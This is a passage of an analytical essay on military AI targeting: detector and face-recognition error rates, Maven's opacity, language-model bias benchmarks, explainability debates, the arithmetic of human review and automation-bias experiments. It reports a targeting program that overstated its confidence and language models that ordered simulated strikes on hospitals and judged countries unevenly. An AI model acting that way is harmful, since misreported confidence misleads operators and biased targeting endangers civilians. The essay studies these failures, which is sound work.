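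The 2024 figures are also too old to describe Maven today. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the current system tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", but that phrase is too vague to compare with 60 per cent.

The published figures do not separate missed targets from false alarms. They also do not compare regions or building styles, so they cannot show whether Maven makes errors more often in some communities than in others.

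A program's confidence scores can also overstate its accuracy. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data and called the program "confidently wrong". Such overconfidence is worse than low accuracy alone, because an operator who sees "90 per cent" beside a target has a reason not to check it.

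The physical causes are familiar from commercial work. Maxar, a satellite-imagery company, lists low sun, steep viewing angles and heavy cloud among the conditions that make vehicles hard to detect, for people as well as for software. In war, camouflage adds to the problem. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because of it. His figure is an estimate, not the result of a controlled test, but a manufacturer has little reason to understate how well its product works.

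### Language models in military and diplomatic tasks

Armed forces are also acquiring language models to summarise intelligence and suggest courses of action. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated air conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six invented countries for 14 turns, choosing their actions from a list of 30. The scenarios were identical except for the region, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

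The number of strikes ordered on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals, differed significantly between models but not between regions. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 such strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5.

Region did affect strikes on dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more of these targets in the Middle East, and 56 per cent more in Eastern Europe, than in the South China Sea. LLaMA-3.1 chose 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. GPT-4o showed no significant difference. Drinkall ran only ten simulations per model in each region, so the test could easily have missed smaller effects.

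*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which uses scenarios that name real countries, reports that models often recommended less escalation and intervention for countries such as China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. This difference might be bias, or it might reflect the models' predictions of how those states would behave. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, researchers can't compare the recommendations with real outcomes to find out which.

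Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, compared language models' answers with what countries had actually done. They drew on 722 records of the UN Security Council and tested four models on its five permanent members. In one test, a model voted as a country's representative on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, and the researchers compared its votes with the real ones. In another, they falsely told the model that a permanent member had vetoed a resolution that had passed, and asked which member was most likely to have done so. The models mostly picked Russia. Across the five tests, the models portrayed China and Russia as more obstructive than the baselines did, and Britain, France and the United States as more supportive.

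In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) used a different standard, equal treatment. They wrote 5,600 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair described the same violation of international law, but with the aggressor and the victim swapped. Another language model scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for differences in wording, severity, argument, legal standards and blame. All seven models they tested were less even-handed about pairs of countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than about fictional or uncontested pairs. The difference ranged from 0.50 to 2.11 points.

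The comparison with other pairs is important because language models are inconsistent even when the countries stay the same. Their answers diverged when the researchers reworded only a prompt's opening sentence, and swapping the countries added another 1.24 points. In some models, much of the gap arose because the model refused the task, or rejected the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries.

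Each standard suits a different job. A staff officer predicting a vote needs a model that matches the record, even if it treats countries differently, while an officer judging whether a strike was lawful needs an answer that doesn't depend on who carried it out. None of these tests involved picking out individual people, so they cannot show how often a model would nominate the wrong person.

### What the remedies achieved

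Rebalancing the training data has sometimes worked well. The Federation of American Scientists reports that after *Gender Shades*, Microsoft balanced its data and quickly made its program much more accurate for Black women. But in some experiments, balanced data still produced unequal accuracy between men and women or between races. Sometimes less balanced data gave fairer and more accurate results.

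One reason is that the images can differ between groups even when each group has the same number. The data set BUPT-Balancedface includes as many Asian and Indian faces as Caucasian and African ones, but the Asian and Indian faces are consistently larger in the picture. Developers also have to pay to collect and label the extra images, and decide which groups to balance.

Separate thresholds require information about each person's group, which most systems lack. NIST suggests a cruder fix: setting a single threshold to suit the group with the highest false-positive rate. This stricter threshold protects that group but makes the software miss more genuine matches in every group. NIST's suggestion is advice, not an experimental result. The number of additional missed matches depends on the program, so a buyer would have to measure it.

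Publishing results for each group has a mixed record of reducing the gaps between them. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of programs that NIST had tested. Some companies substantially narrowed both the absolute and the relative gap within two or three years. Others made fewer errors overall but left the ratio between groups unchanged or increased it. One company's chief scientist said that NIST's results had helped it find and reduce racial gaps, but companies change many things between versions, so the testing may not explain all of the improvement.

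Better images can help too. In Li and colleagues' tests, daylight almost eliminated the gap in miss rates between men and women and lowered the rate for everyone, so detection became fairer without becoming less accurate. Daylight helped much less with children, whom the detectors still missed more than twice as often as adults.

### How far civilian results apply to military sensors

Some gaps found in civilian systems may not occur in military ones, because a thermal camera records heat rather than skin colour and a drone high overhead may never capture a face. Other causes of error are likely to be worse in war, because people in drone images are often small, badly lit and partly hidden. Li and colleagues excluded the hardest cases, so their miss rates may be too low for such images.

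Face recognition can become much less accurate as image quality falls. One leading program missed about one match in 500 when comparing police mugshots with each other, but about one in 30 when comparing kiosk pictures with visa photographs, which are still far better than most surveillance images. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, adds in the talk *Face Recognition* that very low resolution can make two different people look alike to the software, and that both kinds of error increase as a face turns away from the camera. A threshold that developers chose using portraits may therefore produce many more false matches in the field. Some evidence suggests that gaps between groups also widen as the task gets harder, but few large collections of poor-quality images record who is in them.

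The civilian tests are good evidence that large gaps can occur, but they give little indication of how large the gaps are in any particular weapon. The result for children deserves the most attention from armies, because it held for every detector in both studies and has a plausible physical cause. If software that counts civilians near a target misses children at a similar rate, commanders will underestimate the harm.

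Tests of detection and recognition also have a correct answer, since a pedestrian is either there or not. Whether someone is a combatant is much harder to establish, even afterwards, so low error rates on these tests are no reason to expect low error rates in identifying combatants.

Because of secrecy, the public cannot tell how often Maven or similar systems wrongly flag civilian objects, whether their developers count errors separately for different communities, or how the current versions perform in bad weather. Officials and companies now share more about Maven, but few outsiders know how it works, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

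NIST's tests suggest that some of this secrecy is unnecessary, because NIST publishes error rates for each group without releasing its test images or the companies' code. An army has good reason to hide which weather conditions make its software fail, since an enemy could wait for them. An enemy would gain much less from learning how often the software mistakes civilians for targets. Independent testers with security clearance could measure even the figures that have to stay secret.

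## Arguments about what operators need to understand

An army that has measured its software's errors still has to make that knowledge useful to the officer who decides whether to attack a particular house. Experts disagree about how much the officer needs to know. Some would ban any weapon whose user cannot describe what makes it attack. Others think explanations mainly help engineers, and operators learn more by training with the system.

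### What there is to understand

An officer reviewing a house that software has flagged as a suspected command post needs to know what the software was designed to find, which checks it makes and which it leaves to people. Its makers may have designed it to find army headquarters with antennas and guarded gates, not a family home from which a militia sends orders. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes early studies of partly self-driving cars, in which drivers crashed because they thought the car was doing more of the driving than it was. An officer could likewise assume that the software has checked for civilians when nobody has.

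Older weapons made this easier. According to *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, these weapons stay in one place, close to their users, and react to simple target profiles. Users can see the surroundings change and switch the weapon off. An officer reviewing houses across a province has none of these advantages.

The officer should also know what examples the software learned from and how old they are. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an International Committee of the Red Cross study of decision-support systems, says that opponents in war deliberately change their behaviour, which can quickly make training data obsolete. An armed group that realises antennas attract air strikes will take them down. Information about the house ages too, because a phone record may point to a commander who left last week.

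Even a good overall error rate may not hold on a rainy night in a kind of district the software has rarely processed. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* points out that limits on a system's task, area and operating time make its effects easier to foresee.

The officer may want to know why the software picked one house and not the one next door, and how to tell when the software is failing. Failures are often invisible, because a wrong target nomination looks the same on the screen as a right one. A soldier may have no reason to doubt the machine until the shooting is over, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. Some faults, such as a dead sensor, can trigger a warning, but no warning appears when software makes a mistake while working as its makers intended.

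### Why this knowledge is hard to get

In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan of the US Military Academy gives three reasons why people cannot see how such software works. Its owners keep it secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to understand it, and neural networks process information in ways that have no counterpart in human thought. A security clearance deals with the secrecy and a course may supply the knowledge, but the mismatch with human thought remains even for the network's designers.

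Software that follows written rules is usually easier to understand than machine learning. The ICRC study gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. But some rule-based military programs of the 1980s became unmanageable as their makers added rules, so avoiding machine learning does not guarantee that a system will be easy to understand.

Operators may spend months learning how a system behaves, and a software update can change that behavior overnight. Some systems also keep learning while in use. Puscas notes that such a system will learn different things in operations than it did in training, so instructors cannot show operators the version they will eventually use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that performance can also drift without any update as the world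 changes.

Armies also link programs together. One may recognise vehicles, another may match phones to people, and another may rank the resulting targets. If each of five programs in a chain is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right in only 77 per cent of cases. The officer may see a single recommendation at the end, and the ICRC study warns that the only decision left may be whether to trust the whole chain.

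Faster systems leave operators less time to find any of this out. The study cites some estimates that software could cut the time needed to search for and analyse targets from hours to minutes, and from minutes to seconds. In one experiment, a planning tool cut a 16-hour process to 20 minutes. Armies buy these systems largely to act sooner, but faster analysis need not reduce scrutiny if they spend the saved time on checking. US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties recommends "tactical patience".

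### Displays that hide uncertainty

An interface should let operators see what the system is doing, predict what it will do and redirect it. Engineers call these qualities observability, predictability and directability. Designers may respond to the American requirement for "readily understandable" interfaces by simplifying the screen instead. Puscas reports that many specialists object to this because a simple screen hides the system's complexity without reducing it.

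Puscas asks whether an 87 per cent probability that a house is a lawful target is enough to attack, and what the remaining 13 per cent means. It could mean that the building is an empty house or a school full of people. The 87 per cent figure may also be far too high, as the estimates from the US Air Force targeting program were.

A more useful display would show how often past recommendations with the same score proved correct in similar places, and how many cases that figure is based on. It would list the sources behind the recommendation with their dates, and mark the districts where the software has barely been tested. Designers also have to find out what operators do. In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to aim the camera rather than steer the aircraft, so designers worked on interfaces without direct controls for roll, pitch and yaw. An officer checking targets may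 similarly prefer quick access to the raw video over a more detailed score.

No display keeps people alert indefinitely. The more reliable a machine is, the less closely operators watch it and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. The British defence ministry has suggested giving operators specific objects to search for on the screen. Mica Endsley, an expert whom Puscas interviewed, thinks they need meaningful tasks to stay engaged.

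### Predictable but opaque, and the reverse

Diplomats often ask for "transparency", a word that covers several different qualities. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on military AI, lists explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability among them, and a system can have some of these without the others.

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study (Holland Michel, 2020), describes a hypothetical drone that maps a network of tunnels on its own. The drone may be extremely reliable, but its operators cannot predict what it will do in the tunnels because they do not know what it will encounter there. If it follows a few written rules, it is still understandable, because the operators could make sense of every turn afterwards without having foreseen any of them.

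A system can also be predictable without being understandable. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) compares opaque weapons with the dogs that armies use in combat. A handler cannot inspect a dog's reasons, but after long training together can usually predict what it will do. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and doubts that a written explanation would let a stranger do the same.

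Wood answers the tunnel example by arguing that nobody knows exactly what a human soldier would do in the tunnel either. He thinks operators need to foresee how the system will respond to a given situation, even if they cannot foresee which situations will arise. Testing can help operators predict the system's responses, and an army can make the situations more predictable by limiting where the drone goes and for how long.

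### A ban on weapons that users cannot explain

In the podcast *Predictability & understanding technology* (2021), Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi of the British campaign group Article 36 argue that states should prohibit weapons that their users cannot sufficiently understand. They reason that a user who does not understand a weapon cannot predict its effects, and therefore cannot judge whether an attack is lawful.

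The group wants a user to be able to describe, before an attack, the external conditions that will make the weapon use force. It does not expect soldiers to read computer code. Moyes gives the example of a weapon that has learned to recognise tanks from pictures. If nobody knows which features it responds to, its user can say only that it attacks things that look like tanks, which explains very little.

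This argument is strongest against a weapon that changes its own target profile after launch, since nobody could describe beforehand what it will attack. It is weaker against a weapon whose software stays fixed, because an army could test it on thousands of buses, tractors and wrecks and discover, for example, that at dusk it confuses tractors carrying long pipes with tanks. Its users could then usefully describe what sets it off without knowing which pixels are responsible. Their description would hold only in conditions like those of the tests, so the army would have to use the weapon only in such conditions.

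So people may be able to predict what a weapon will do without understanding how it works, as the combat dogs also suggest. There is a good case for banning weapons whose behaviour nobody can characterise, but extending the ban to every weapon whose inner workings nobody can trace would need a further argument.

### Experience in place of explanation

Wood thinks that militaries expect too much from explanations. Simple autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, do not need them. When a more advanced weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. Before launch, a list of everything that might influence the weapon would be incomplete or too long to use.

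If a person supervises the weapon, a short explanation may leave out the factor that caused a mistake, and a long one takes time the person does not have. Wood also fears that explanations will persuade armies that any soldier with general training can run any system. He would reserve explanations for the engineers who build and repair the software, and give each system dedicated handlers who train with it from early on.

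Wood is persuasive about time pressure. But a dog handler sees at once when the dog goes for the wrong person, whereas a targeting officer may never learn whether a target was a fighter. Without that feedback, experience can make the officer more confident without making them more accurate. Unlike a dog, a system can also change its behaviour after a software update. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false positives, even if they miss more targets.

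Feedback also explains why people can safely leave some tasks to a machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the F/A-18's control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer finds the right angle more reliably than they do. Kahn uses the case to show that adding human control can make a system less safe. But catapult launches differ from choosing houses to bomb, because one launch closely resembles the next and everyone on deck can see a failure.

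### Human reasoning as the comparison

People cannot fully explain their own decisions either. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to say Tide when researchers asked them to name a laundry detergent, but they gave reasons such as liking the box. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs, and the researcher sometimes then showed them the woman they had rejected as if they had chosen her. They noticed only 25 per cent of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

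Kovite, a military lawyer, finds the same weakness in soldiers. In 2011 American soldiers in Afghanistan, who had been attacked in the area every day for a week, called in an air strike on what they took to be armed men building a fighting position. The strike hit girls cutting grass with sickles. Before American forces struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, one of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians and was told that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. Kovite argues that software that shows how it reached a decision could be easier to correct than soldiers.

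Armies should compare machines with real soldiers, who don't fully understand their own judgement. Engineers can also run a model thousands of times, changing one detail each time, which nobody can do with a person. But decision-support software adds the machine's opaque judgement to the human's instead of replacing it. A flaw in the software can also affect more cases than one soldier's bad habit, because it recurs wherever the army uses the software. Kovite expects a well-designed algorithm to resist the soldiers' bias towards seeing danger, but an algorithm that learned from those soldiers' reports could just as well inherit it.

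### Whether an unexplained process can satisfy the law

The law forbids indiscriminate attacks. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks whether an attack can count as discriminate when nobody can explain how the software produced its result. He also asks whether good test results are enough, since software may reach right answers through faulty reasoning that could later produce a disastrous one.

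Boothby mostly leaves these questions open. He expects states to require more trustworthiness for more dangerous uses, up to complete confidence for a decision to use nuclear weapons. Commanders could then assume that a system their state had issued was lawful within its stated limits. This makes testing demanding, because testers would have to reproduce the data and tasks of real operations.

On human fallibility, Boothby replies that people can identify and learn from human errors, while the cause of a machine's error may remain unknown. Kovite's experiments weaken that contrast, because a soldier may sincerely give a wrong account of a mistake.

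Sullivan makes a stronger claim for explanations. Commanders must verify that a target is military, and Sullivan argues that this is difficult if they do not know what information led to the recommendation or how the software weighed it. Knowing the information matters more than knowing the weighting. An officer can examine video of a house and dated phone records without understanding the network that combined them, but one who sees only the recommendation can rely only on the software's reputation.

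An army could reasonably use an opaque model to suggest where to look if officers then verify each target from evidence they can examine themselves. An autonomous weapon attacks without that check, so the case for using it has to rest on thorough testing and tight limits on its targets, area and operating time.

### What explainable AI offers, and how it misleads

*Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022) describes two approaches to explainable AI. Developers can build a model simple enough for people to follow, or add a separate program that estimates why an opaque model gave its answer. LIME, a popular program of the second kind, alters parts of the input and records how the output changes. If the score a model gives a house drops sharply when the antenna on its roof is hidden, the antenna probably mattered.

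A tool that explains software's output can show when the software reached a right answer for a wrong reason. Mohan mentions software that recognised pictures of horses by their copyright tags. An explanation that highlighted the tag would have revealed the fault. Similarly, an officer who learns that a house scored highly because the software classified a water tank as a radar has a good reason to reject the score.

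Plausible explanations can also mislead. Wood cites an image program that analysed a photograph of a dog. One heatmap marked the areas that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, and it looked almost identical to the heatmap for a flute. A heatmap shows which parts of a picture affected the score, but not why. An officer who sees a roof highlighted may assume a sensible reason that had nothing to do with the result.

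Several explanations can fit the same output, and current tools cannot identify the one the user needs. LIME, one such tool, is sometimes unreliable, according to Puscas. A persuasive explanation may also lead people to trust a recommendation they should have checked, and researchers have tested for this effect in experiments. According to Mohan, reviews of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found that the effort of interpreting explanations could make users perform worse. Kovite quotes researchers from that programme who called it "fundamentally unethical" to use a simplified description to increase trust when users cannot understand its limitations.

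Many developers accept the problems of opaque models because they believe simple models are less accurate. Sullivan notes that opaque models may not always perform better. An army should measure the difference in accuracy on its own task before giving up a model its officers could understand.

### What a human check catches

An invented example illustrates how much a reviewer's information can affect the number of errors they catch. Software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer with independent information catches 70 of the errors, while one who sees only the data that the software used catches 10. Each also rejects 45 (5 per cent) of the 900 correct recommendations.

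| | No review | Software's own data | Independent information |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors caught | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Recommendations approved | 1,000 | 945 | 885 |
| Errors approved | 100 | 90 | 30 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 10% | 9.5% | 3.4% |

Review by someone who sees only the software's data is hardly better than no review. If the software has linked a phone to the wrong man, the phone record will lead the reviewer to the same man.

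The general rule is simple. Let *c* be the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects, and *r* the share of correct ones. Then:

wrong approvals / correct approvals = (wrong recommendations / correct recommendations) × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *r*)

With independent information, this gives 100/900 × 0.30/0.95, or about 0.035 (30 wrong approvals to 855 correct ones). When *c* equals *r*, the review does not change the share of errors. For example, a reviewer who tossed a coin would approve about half of the recommended targets, and about 10 per cent of those approved would still be wrong. A check is informative only to the extent that the reviewer rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

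The time operators have for each review also matters. At 20 seconds each, a length some sources have reported from Gaza, 1,000 reviews take about 5.6 hours. At 20 minutes each, they take 333 hours, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. If the short reviews catch 10 errors and the long ones catch 70, each additional error caught takes about five and a half more hours of review, which is little time to prevent an attack on the wrong house.

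Extra review time helps only if reviewers use it to obtain new information. Studying the same mistaken phone record for 20 minutes may achieve no more than studying it for 20 seconds, while a brief look at live video showing children in the yard could settle the matter. The ICRC recommends that users be able to check an output against another source, have time to deliberate, and be free in practice to disregard the output.

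Independence is a matter of degree, and drone video can be less independent of phone records than it looks. If an analyst sends the drone because of those records and tells the crew that they are watching a command post, the crew may interpret every visitor as a fighter. An army could reduce this effect by asking an analyst to describe the house before learning what the software recommended. If it cannot spare 333 hours, it could reserve long reviews for a random sample of cases and those where an error is most likely or would do the most harm.

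### Errors that no single case reveals

Even careful reviewers can miss a bias against one community. Suppose 700 of a system's 1,000 recommendations concern community A and 49 of them are wrong, while 300 concern community B and 51 are wrong. The error rate is 7 per cent for A and 17 per cent for B. At 20 minutes a case, a reviewer gets through 24 cases in an eight-hour shift, about 17 from A and 7 from B. On average, about one case from each community is wrong, so even a reviewer who identifies every error sees nothing unusual.

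The army's records may not show the difference either. If reviewers who see only the software's data catch a tenth of the errors in each community, they will find about five in A and five in B. Explanations of individual cases do not help, because "frequent calls to a known fighter" sounds equally reasonable in both. Reviewers also see only what the software flags, so they never see the fighters it overlooked or the civilians near a target whom it failed to detect.

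An officer cannot detect such a skew from the house on the screen. Somebody has to combine the results of many reviews, check a random sample of cases against independent information, including cases the software did not flag, and count the errors separately for each community. The army can then tell its officers that about one recommendation in six is wrong in community B, compared with one in 14 in community A.

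## Experiments on how people use machine advice about targets

Researchers have begun showing soldiers, cadets and civilians pictures, videos or target files with advice attached, to measure whether they reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. The results conflict. Civilians sometimes abandoned right answers on an algorithm's advice, Israeli personnel trusted a machine less than a human analyst, and on-screen labels had no measurable effect on Australian cadets.

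Over-reliance can cause errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. These experiments mostly measured errors of commission.

### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, identify aircraft as belonging to their own military or an enemy's. Participants could tell them apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In each of the ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

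Participants gave a first answer, then usually received advice and could change it. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser was thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Participants switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They switched more often in the harder rounds and when the adviser was thoroughly tested. More skilled participants switched less often. After AI advice, people who had got every practice picture wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

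Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's background in AI, using questions about familiarity, experience and factual knowledge. Switching after AI advice was most common among people with a moderate background:

| Measure of AI background | Switching at lowest level | Peak | Switching at highest level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
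| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot recognise its limits.

The curve includes every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it does not prove that account on its own. The fall from 25 to 16 per cent could reflect better judgement or more stubbornness. Another analysis offers some support for better judgement. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased.

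Few people were at the top of the scale, however, and only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it cannot show how a course would change any of them. If people move along the curve as they learn, a short introduction to AI could make soldiers rely on it more, and only longer training would reverse that.

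### West Point cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to identify aircraft differently from the people who would do it in a real operation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

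The main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trials analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

These percentages are shares of all the trials analysed, including those in which the AI was right. A second analysis used only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. Its predicted rates of following wrong advice were 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets. The two sets of figures are consistent, because about half the advice was wrong. The second set better shows how often people follow a system's mistakes. The estimate for cadets is imprecise because it is based on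 only 20 errors, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

The 45 per cent figure for rejecting correct advice is harder to interpret. According to the article, the AI contradicted the participant's first answer in all of these trials, but the totals are too large for that. With five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of them, 702 civilians would produce about 1,560 trials and 236 cadets about 524. The totals in the table are close to these numbers, so they probably include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, about nine in ten people who received correct advice were counted as rejecting it, and many of them had been right from the start.

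This matters because the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, who did little better than guessing. An invented example with 100 trials of correct advice for each group shows how equal totals could hide a difference:

| | More skilled group | Less skilled group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right first time, kept the answer | 80 | 50 |
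| Wrong first time, switched | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong first time, kept the answer | 10 | 40 |
| Total that did not switch | 90 | 90 |
| Share rejecting advice that contradicted them | 50% | 80% |

Both groups keep their first answers in 90 trials, but the less skilled group is much more resistant to correction. The published totals therefore cannot show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

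The result on wrong advice is more solid, but its cause is unclear. The civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots became popular, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but three years of experience with chatbots that make things up could well affect how people treat an algorithm's advice. The civilians came from nine countries, and 43 per cent of them were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, for which they received a little course credit.

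Skill may also explain part of the gap, since someone who recognises the aircraft needs less advice. Adjusting for practice scores should have removed some of this effect, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

### When switching is the right response

A participant who wants to be right as often as possible should not always follow the advice or always ignore it. Suppose a person is right with probability *q*, the adviser is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, one of them must be right. The probability that it is the adviser is:

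*a*(1 − *q*) / [*a*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *a*)]

This probability is above one half only when *a* is greater than *q*, so the person should switch if the adviser is more accurate than they are. For a cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time, an adviser with 90 per cent accuracy would be right in 73 per cent of disagreements, and one with 50 per cent accuracy would be right in 23 per cent.

In the aircraft experiments, the advice was right only about half the time, regardless of what participants were told about its testing. Participants who could do better than guessing should therefore have kept their first answers. This means many "rejections of correct advice" were good decisions that happened to produce wrong answers, which is not what people usually mean by algorithm aversion.

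The adviser described as thoroughly tested was no more accurate than the one described as still in testing, but participants had no way of knowing this, and the descriptions implied otherwise. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the tested adviser, while the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is well calibrated. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had heard, but their trust did not match the advisers' actual accuracy. In the field, operators who heed such assurances are only as well calibrated as the assurances are honest, so the overconfident US Air Force targeting program would have misled them.

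### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, researchers reconstructed a real military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the plan to have personnel assess target intelligence from either an AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human analysts because they had doubts about the AI's limits and who would be accountable.

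Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that the personnel approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

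This experiment is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine. The participants belonged to a military that uses such software, and there were far more of them than in the cadet studies. But the experiment compared trust in software with trust in people, and operators can trust both too much. For example, an officer might approve 95 per cent of recommendations from people and 90 per cent of those from software. That officer prefers the human recommendations but may still approve most of the software's mistakes.

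The greater reluctance when many civilians are at risk need not be irrational either. Suppose an officer thinks a human analyst's target is 90 per cent likely to be genuine and the software's 85 per cent. Both targets pass if the officer requires 80 per cent certainty to strike an isolated building, but only the analyst's passes if the officer requires 88 per cent to strike beside a school. A small, constant difference in trust can therefore affect decisions only when the stakes are high. Whether the officer is wrong to trust the software less depends on how accurate it is.

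### Whether more detail improved the decisions

*Black Box Warfare* reports that explainable AI reduced algorithm aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). A reader commenting on that page describes the extra information from the explainable AI as three points of source data.

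A higher approval rate is an improvement only if the additional strikes are on real targets. In an invented example, software recommends 100 targets, 80 of them real. Officers approve 60 without supporting detail and 75 with it, which is also how many they approve when a human analyst recommends the targets.

| | No detail | Detail raises approval of everything | Detail helps officers find errors |
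|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Genuine targets approved | 48 | 60 | 71 |
| Wrong targets approved | 12 | 15 | 4 |
| Total approved | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 20% | 20% | 5% |

In both right-hand columns, detailed explanations close the gap in approval rates with the human analyst. The officers approve three more wrong targets than before in one column and eight fewer in the other. Approval rates alone do not show which outcome occurred, so closing the gap is not evidence that the explanations made decisions more accurate.

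An experiment could largely settle the dispute over whether explanations help operators or merely reassure them. It would include some recommendations known to be wrong, each with a fault that the extra detail in the explanation reveals, such as reliance on a phone record from before the suspect moved out. If the detail is useful, participants would approve fewer of those targets and more of the sound ones.

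The operator's attitudes may matter too. According to the reader's comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If that is accurate, two officers given the same recommendation and explanation could make different decisions for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

### Australian cadets and labels on a screen

In the aircraft and Israeli experiments, participants received advice about a case, but another kind of aid labels objects directly on a video feed. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested this kind of aid in 2024 with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each participant played the gunner of a remote weapon that was protecting colleagues 500 metres away. They watched 12 clips of a stranger approaching,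 each about 20 seconds long, and decided whether to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

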